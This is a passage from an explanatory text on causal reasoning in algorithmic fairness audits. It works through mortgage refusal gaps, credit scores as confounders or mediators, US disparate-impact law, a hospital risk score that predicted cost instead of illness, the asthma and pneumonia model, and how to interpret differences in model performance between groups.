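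Lenders often attributed these extra refusals to incomplete applications or information they could not verify. Either problem could come from the applicant or from staff giving less help. In a survey of people who did get mortgages, Black borrowers were far more likely than similar white borrowers to have redone paperwork because of delays. But the unexplained gap for Black applicants was 1.9 points wider at online lenders that automate more of the process. If prejudiced staff caused the gap, one would expect it to be narrower there.

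Bhutta and colleagues conclude that the 2-point gap overstates how differently lenders treat Black applicants. Hidden risk factors make that plausible, but the evidence does not show how much of the gap they explain.

### Two graphs for the credit score

The associations' objection treats the credit score as an omitted confounder. Strictly speaking, it can't confound the effect of race, because nobody's credit score affects their race. But it can confound the effect of *what the lender sees* on the application. The graph is then

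- recorded race ← applicant's background → credit score → refusal
- recorded race → refusal.

Comparing refusal rates by recorded race mixes the lender's response to race with its response to credit scores. Adjusting for the score separates the two, much as a résumé test does by changing only the applicant's name.

In the other graph, the cause is the applicant's race itself:

- race → credit score → refusal
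- race → refusal.

The score is now a mediator, and it can reflect earlier discrimination. In an example from Bhutta and colleagues, a person who faces discrimination from employers may fall behind on debts and get a lower score. Adjusting for the score removes the effect of that history on refusals, which is a mistake if the audit is meant to measure it.

The regression gives 2 points under either graph. The other 7 points come from comparing people with different credit if the first graph is right, and are part of the effect of race if the second is right and no confounder contributes to the gap.

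Kruskal's objection in the Berkeley case, that a mediator may share a hidden cause with the outcome, applies here too. Family wealth might raise both an applicant's score and their savings. If discrimination lowers Black applicants' scores, a Black applicant with a score of 700 may be wealthier, and so a safer borrower, than a white applicant with the same score. Comparing applicants with equal scores would then hide bias. The program rated Black applicants as slightly riskier than white ones with the same records, which suggests that the overall difference is in the opposite direction.

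### Three verdicts on one lender

A path-specific effect is the change in an outcome when the protected attribute changes along chosen paths only. Everything on the other paths stays as it would have been without the change. The direct effect is the simplest case. Let Y(r, s) be the refusal decision for a person whom the lender treats as belonging to race r and who has score s, and let S(r) be the score that person would have had as a member of race r. Then

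direct effect = E[ Y(Black, S(white)) ] − E[ Y(white, S(white)) ].

Suppose a lender refuses 5% of white applicants with good credit scores and 30% of those with poor ones. Under a scheme to widen access to credit, it is more lenient with Black applicants, refusing 4% of those with good scores and 24% of those with poor ones. But 60% of Black applicants have poor scores, compared with 20% of white applicants, so overall the lender refuses 16% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants.

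Suppose also that credit agencies hold less complete records on Black applicants, and that this causes some of the difference in scores. With equally complete records, only 45% of Black applicants would have poor scores. If race has no confounders and the scores share no hidden causes with refusal, we can start with white applicants and change one path at a time.

| Path changed | Refusal rate | Change in points |
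|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| Race → refusal | 8% | −2 |
| Race → missed payments → score → refusal | 13% | +5 |
| Race → incomplete records → score → refusal | 16% | +3 |

An auditor who looks only at the direct effect finds that the lender favours Black applicants by 2 points. The total effect is 6 points against them. An auditor who accepts missed payments as a reason for refusal, but not incomplete records, adds the direct effect (−2) to the effect through incomplete records (3) and finds a disadvantage of 1 point.

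The order of the changes also matters. If the direct path were changed last, its effect would be −4 points, because the lender's leniency helps most at poor scores and more applicants would by then have poor scores. An auditor has to state which version they calculated.

Some path-specific effects can't be calculated from any data without further assumptions. Suppose income affects refusal both directly and through the credit score, and an auditor accepts only the direct route. To calculate the effect through the score, the auditor needs to know how the lender would treat a person with one income on the application and a score that reflects a different income. These are the incomes the same person would have had as a member of each race, and nobody can observe both.

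Better data could make every figure in the table more accurate, but as in the Berkeley case, it could not settle which paths the lender is responsible for. One person may hold the lender responsible only for its own treatment of applicants, while another may argue that a lender that relies on credit scores should answer for their known faults. Bhutta and colleagues chose to study only whether lenders treat similar applicants differently, so their finding that discrimination plays a small role does not cover errors in credit records or discrimination by employers.

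### Who applies and who repays

Every figure so far covers only people who applied. A lender usually checks a would-be borrower's credit before a formal application and may discourage them from going further. If lenders discourage Black borrowers more, the Black borrowers who still apply may be unusually strong candidates. Equal refusal rates would then hide bias, as they did in the invented department where the only women who applied were well prepared.

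Bhutta and colleagues looked for this by comparing the number of credit checks with the number of applications. After a check, Black borrowers were somewhat more likely than white borrowers to apply and Hispanic borrowers somewhat less likely, so they found no consistent sign of bias. But the credit checks came from people who already had a mortgage, so the comparison provides little evidence about renters whom a lender discouraged from buying a first home.

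Their check on whether lenders understate minority applicants' incomes has a similar gap. They compared the incomes borrowers reported in a survey with those lenders recorded, and found no sign of understatement. But the survey covered only people who had obtained a mortgage, so it missed anyone refused because a lender had understated their income.

Both studies also excluded withdrawn applications. Researchers and advocates told The Markup that some lenders had delayed applications until people gave up, and those cases are not included in the refusal rate.

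Average default rates among approved borrowers can be a misleading test of whether a lender demands more of Black applicants. The reasoning behind the test is that Black applicants approved under a stricter standard should default less often. Nobody knows, however, whether the people the lender refused would have repaid. The invented lender below approves every white applicant but refuses the riskiest Black applicants.

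| Chance of default | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50, all approved | 24, all approved |
| 6% | 30, all approved | 56, all approved |
| 10% | 20, all approved | 20, all refused |
| Average among those approved | 4.8% | 4.8% |

The default rates are equal even though the lender refuses 20 Black applicants it would have approved if they were white. To detect this, an auditor would have to compare the riskiest people approved in each group, but the lender's data record only whether each borrower defaulted. Bhutta and colleagues add that defaults are a poor guide to profit when the government guarantees many of the loans. They therefore compared approval rates instead.

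### What US law compares

American law has two standards of discrimination, and they call for different comparisons. One of them, disparate treatment, means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. To test for it, an auditor compares applicants with the same risk factors, so adjusting for credit scores is right.

"Disparate impact" means applying a neutral rule that harms one group more than another without a sufficient business reason, as with the diploma requirement in *Griggs*. Suppose the underwriting program accepts credit scores of 620 or higher, but a lender requires at least 640, which excludes an additional 10% of Black applicants and 4% of white applicants. Adjusting for credit scores would hide this disparity, because the lender treats applicants with the same score alike. The auditor should compare each group's refusal rate with and without the lender's requirement.

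The lender could then defend the rule by showing that it reduces defaults. Bhutta and colleagues found that stricter lenders had fewer late payments on FHA loans and loans to military families, which would support this defence. But they question whether stricter standards are fully justified when the government bears most of the risk. They conclude that tougher enforcement would do little to narrow the refusal gap. This follows only for enforcement against disparate treatment, because enforcement against disparate impact could also apply to the lenders' extra requirements.

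In 2026 the federal government moved to abandon the second standard. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all kinds of lending, and since 1977 its main regulation had said that Congress intended an "effects test". On 22 April the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that removes this test and states that the Act does not allow disparate-impact claims. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* links the change to a presidential order of April 2025 against disparate-impact enforcement. The rule took effect on 21 July, but according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the bureau had already stopped using the standard in its supervision and enforcement.

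The courts may not accept the bureau's reading (Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the rule (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). This was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

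Mortgage lenders must also obey the Fair Housing Act, and the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Act allows disparate-impact claims. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted regulations on such claims in 2013, narrowed them in 2020 and restored them in 2023 after a court had struck down the narrower version, according to Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026). In January 2026 the department proposed to remove them (HUD, 2026). Removing the regulations would not overturn the Supreme Court's reading of the Act.

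Many states have their own laws against disparate impact, and Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* advises lenders to keep testing for it. In September, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). That month, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders to consider race, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

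That conflict could arise for the invented lender with the access scheme. The scheme offsets part of the gap that arises through credit scores, but does so by treating Black applicants more leniently than others with the same score. The CFPB's April rule also bars some schemes of this kind. A lender can avoid the conflict by changing its requirements for everyone, for instance by accepting a score of 620, as the underwriting program does.

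## A health-care risk score that predicted cost

American hospitals offer extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, to patients with complicated illnesses. Places are limited, so many hospitals use a commercial risk score to choose patients. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found that one widely used score understated how ill Black patients were. The score predicted how much patients would cost, but hospitals were using it to find those who most needed care. It did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and white patients.

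### Sicker at the same score

Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same scores.

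Comparing selection rates would not have revealed this. Black patients made up 12% of the records but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the score selected about 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients. Black patients also had more chronic conditions on average (1.9, against 1.2 for white patients), so their higher selection rate does not show that the score favoured them.

To estimate the size of the problem, the researchers repeatedly replaced a white patient above the cutoff with a sicker Black patient below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, write that a closer measure of need would have produced this increase, but the simulation doesn't show that. It used patients' actual illnesses,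 which an algorithm would have to predict, and it only moved places from white patients to Black ones. When the researchers trained an algorithm to predict illness, the Black share was 26.7%.

### Two causes of cost

Illness raises a patient's costs, but only if the patient gets treatment. The causal graph therefore needs two paths into cost:

- illness → cost
- race → access to care → cost.

"Access" here covers everything that determines whether a sick person gets care. Even insured patients may lack transport or be unable to leave work, and these problems are more common among poorer people. Black patients may also trust doctors less, or get worse treatment from them. Obermeyer and colleagues cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors. Those with Black doctors accepted more preventive care. In Obermeyer and colleagues' data, care for Black patients cost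 $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

Suppose each condition costs $2,000 a year for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, who get less treatment. A program that predicts cost perfectly gives the same $8,000 score to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. In symbols,

E[cost | score, Black] = E[cost | score, white], but

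E[illness | score, Black] > E[illness | score, white].

The real score came close to this. Among patients whose scores were in the top 5%, average costs the following year were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

The program could reflect access to care without data on anyone's race because its inputs included the previous year's costs. In the invented example, a program given only the number of conditions would predict the same cost for everyone with five. It would overestimate the costs of Black patients, but it would rank people correctly by illness. Cost is thus a faulty measure of need, just as new arrests can be a faulty measure of crime, and predicting cost more accurately can make the selection less fair.

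### Changing what the program predicts

Obermeyer and colleagues tested this explanation by training three programs to predict different outcomes, using the same data and method and again leaving out race. The table describes the 3% of patients each program ranked highest.

| Outcome the program predicts | Black share | Share of everyone's costs | Share of everyone's active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
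| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost, from emergencies and hospital stays | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the outcome the score predicted nearly doubled the Black share. This is strong evidence about the program because the researchers changed one part of its design and kept the rest the same. It doesn't explain why Black patients cost less, which depends on causes outside the program.

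The researchers could run this test because they had the program's inputs, its scores, and patients' health and costs in the following year. From the scores alone, they would have learned only that the program selected Black patients more often. If they had also compared the scores with costs, they would have found that the predictions were accurate for both groups. They found the gap only when they added medical records. Those who studied COMPAS, by contrast, had neither its formula nor many of its inputs.

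The number of chronic conditions is also an imperfect measure of need, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it counts. Black patients had fewer outpatient visits, so their records may understate their illnesses. Hospitals also assume that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care. That is a causal claim about the effect of that care, and none of the three programs tests it.

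### The developer's reply

Optum, the part of UnitedHealth Group that developed the score, repeated the analysis on its own data, covering about 3.7 million patients, and got the same result. It counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among white patients with the same scores. When Optum and the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined cost and health, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. These figures come from using a corrected score to rank patients in existing records, so they don't show who received extra care after a correction.

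Optum still called the researchers' conclusions "misleading". According to the AI Incident Database, which reproduces a news report, the company said that hospitals should use the cost model alongside other information, especially the doctor's expertise. But the study had examined what doctors did with the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random among those with similar scores, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health would have raised the share to 29.2%.

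New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth on 25 October 2019, telling it to stop using the product, Impact Pro, unless it could show that the product did not discriminate. As Government Technology reported, the company answered that the researchers had confirmed that the model was "highly predictive of cost". This was true but did not answer the criticism that cost is a poor guide to need.

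Later research supports the explanation and adds to it. Singh and Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, found the same bias in models they trained on a nationally representative survey, so it was not limited to one hospital or company. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, showed that the choice of inputs matters as well as the choice of outcome. They trained two models to predict cost, using a synthetic version of the hospital data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to protect patients' privacy. One model used all 150 inputs, and the other used 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. However many places the programme had, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the next year, and more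 Black patients.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a condition under which leaving out an input is sure to help. Let Y be the true outcome, Y′ the recorded one, Z the input in question and X the other inputs. If the prediction is linear in Z, one should omit Z when

sign Cov(Y, Z | X) = −sign Cov(Y′, Z | X).

For example, among people with the same recorded illnesses, those who live near a clinic might cost more but be healthier a year later. A program that predicts cost would then be better at finding sick people if it didn't know where they lived. Checking whether this is so requires data on the true outcome, which developers who rely on a substitute usually lack, so they have to assume something about how the substitute came about, even though they only want to make predictions.

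### Why asthma seemed to protect people

Even an accurately recorded outcome can mislead. In the mid-1990s, an American project trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One program produced readable rules, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports the same pattern in a newer model trained on 14,199 of the project's patients.

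Their explanation is that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that fewer of them died. If so, asthma raises the risk of death directly and lowers it through treatment. None of the model's 46 inputs records treatment, so the model learns only the combined effect.

Suppose 20% of asthma patients and 12% of other patients would die if treated at home. In hospital, intensive care cuts the asthma patients' death rate to 6%, while ordinary care cuts the others' to 10%. The records show that asthma patients die less often, so a program trained on them would send asthma patients home first, where 20% would die. The records contain

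P(death | asthma) under the usual care,

but a hospital deciding whom to admit needs

P(death | asthma, do(treat at home)).

Testing the program on more patients from the same hospitals would not expose the error, because those patients received the same care. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but its researchers considered them too risky to use. They could have corrected the asthma problem, but they could not read the networks to find similar patterns. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight for asthma and change it.

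The intensive-care explanation is plausible, but little published evidence supports it. Caruana and colleagues cite no treatment records. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, attributes the explanation to doctors at a project meeting, who said that the rule was probably a true pattern and that most of these patients had probably gone straight into hospital. Slides by Caruana (2017) add that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner.

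Sending these patients home would be dangerous if intensive care saved them, but part of their advantage might remain at home if they came in earlier with milder pneumonia. Records of treatment and of when symptoms began would help show how much each explanation contributes. Sending some asthma patients home at random would give a clearer answer, but in his slides Caruana rules out collecting such data as unethical.

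The newer model adds up a separate term for each input, so an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it to raise the predicted risk. The data can't show how large the corrected effect should be. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care, but recommend investigating before changing the model.

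Whether the original model needs correcting depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers it good for health insurers but not for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the usual care, which the uncorrected model predicts.

### When unequal performance is not unfair

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently across groups whose health differs. Yet auditors often measure a model's performance separately for each group (disaggregated evaluation) and treat any gap as a sign of unfairness.

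Suppose that in every group, 40% of people with high blood pressure and 10% of those with normal blood pressure develop a disease. A model flags everyone with high blood pressure.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 50 people, 20 become ill | 20 people, 8 become ill |
| Normal blood pressure | 50 people, 5 become ill | 80 people, 8 become ill |
| Ill people the model flagged | 20 of 25 (80%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |

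The model misses half of the ill people in group B and a fifth of those in group A. Yet it treats people with the same blood pressure alike, and their risk is the same in both groups. The miss rates differ because a larger share of the illness in group B occurs among people with normal blood pressure.

That conclusion depends on a causal assumption. Pfohl and colleagues compare four simple ways groups can differ, without treating group membership itself as a cause. The table shows the results for the best possible model in each case.

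| How the groups differ | Does the same score mean the same risk in both groups? | Are error rates equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Different blood pressure, but the same risk at a given pressure ("covariate shift") | Yes | Not in general |
| Same blood pressure, but an unmeasured cause changes the risk ("outcome shift") | Only if the model uses group membership | Not in general |
| The disease causes the symptoms in the data and is more common in one group ("label shift") | Only if the model uses group membership | Yes, if the model does not use group membership |
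| The disease is equally common but causes different symptoms ("presentation shift") | Only if the model uses group membership | Not in general |

The meaning of a gap in error rates therefore depends on the kind of shift. Under covariate shift, we would expect a gap even from an ideal model. A model that ignores group membership cannot produce a gap under label shift, so an auditor who assumes label shift and finds a gap in such a model has assumed the wrong graph.

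Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population to resemble one group, then comparing the model's performance in that group and in the reweighted population. In the example, matching group B's mix of blood pressures lowers the share of ill people flagged in the population to 50%, the same as in group B, so blood pressure explains the gap. If an unmeasured cause doubled the risk for people in group B with normal blood pressure, the model would flag 33% of ill people in group B and 38% in the reweighted population, and blood pressure would no longer explain the whole gap.

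They also tried this on American census survey data, for which nobody knows the true graph. The measured inputs explained more of the differences between racial groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrolment in public health insurance.

A small remaining gap doesn't prove that a model is good. A model that ignored blood pressure and flagged people at random would also show no difference in performance between groups among people with the same blood pressure. Pfohl and colleagues warn that their comparison can't always distinguish a badly fitted model from a well-fitted one whose performance differs only because the groups differ.

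They also assume that the data record the outcome without bias, which was not true of the hospital score. If an auditor had used cost as the outcome, the score would have passed the test of whether equal scores mean equal risk. In *A Causal Perspective on Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl use synthetic health insurance data to show how evaluating a model on a biased substitute hides its unfairness on the true outcome. Ragnedda and Ruiu therefore propose that audits identify who chose the outcome and explain why it represents the institution's actual goal. For the hospital score, that would have meant justifying the use of cost to measure need.
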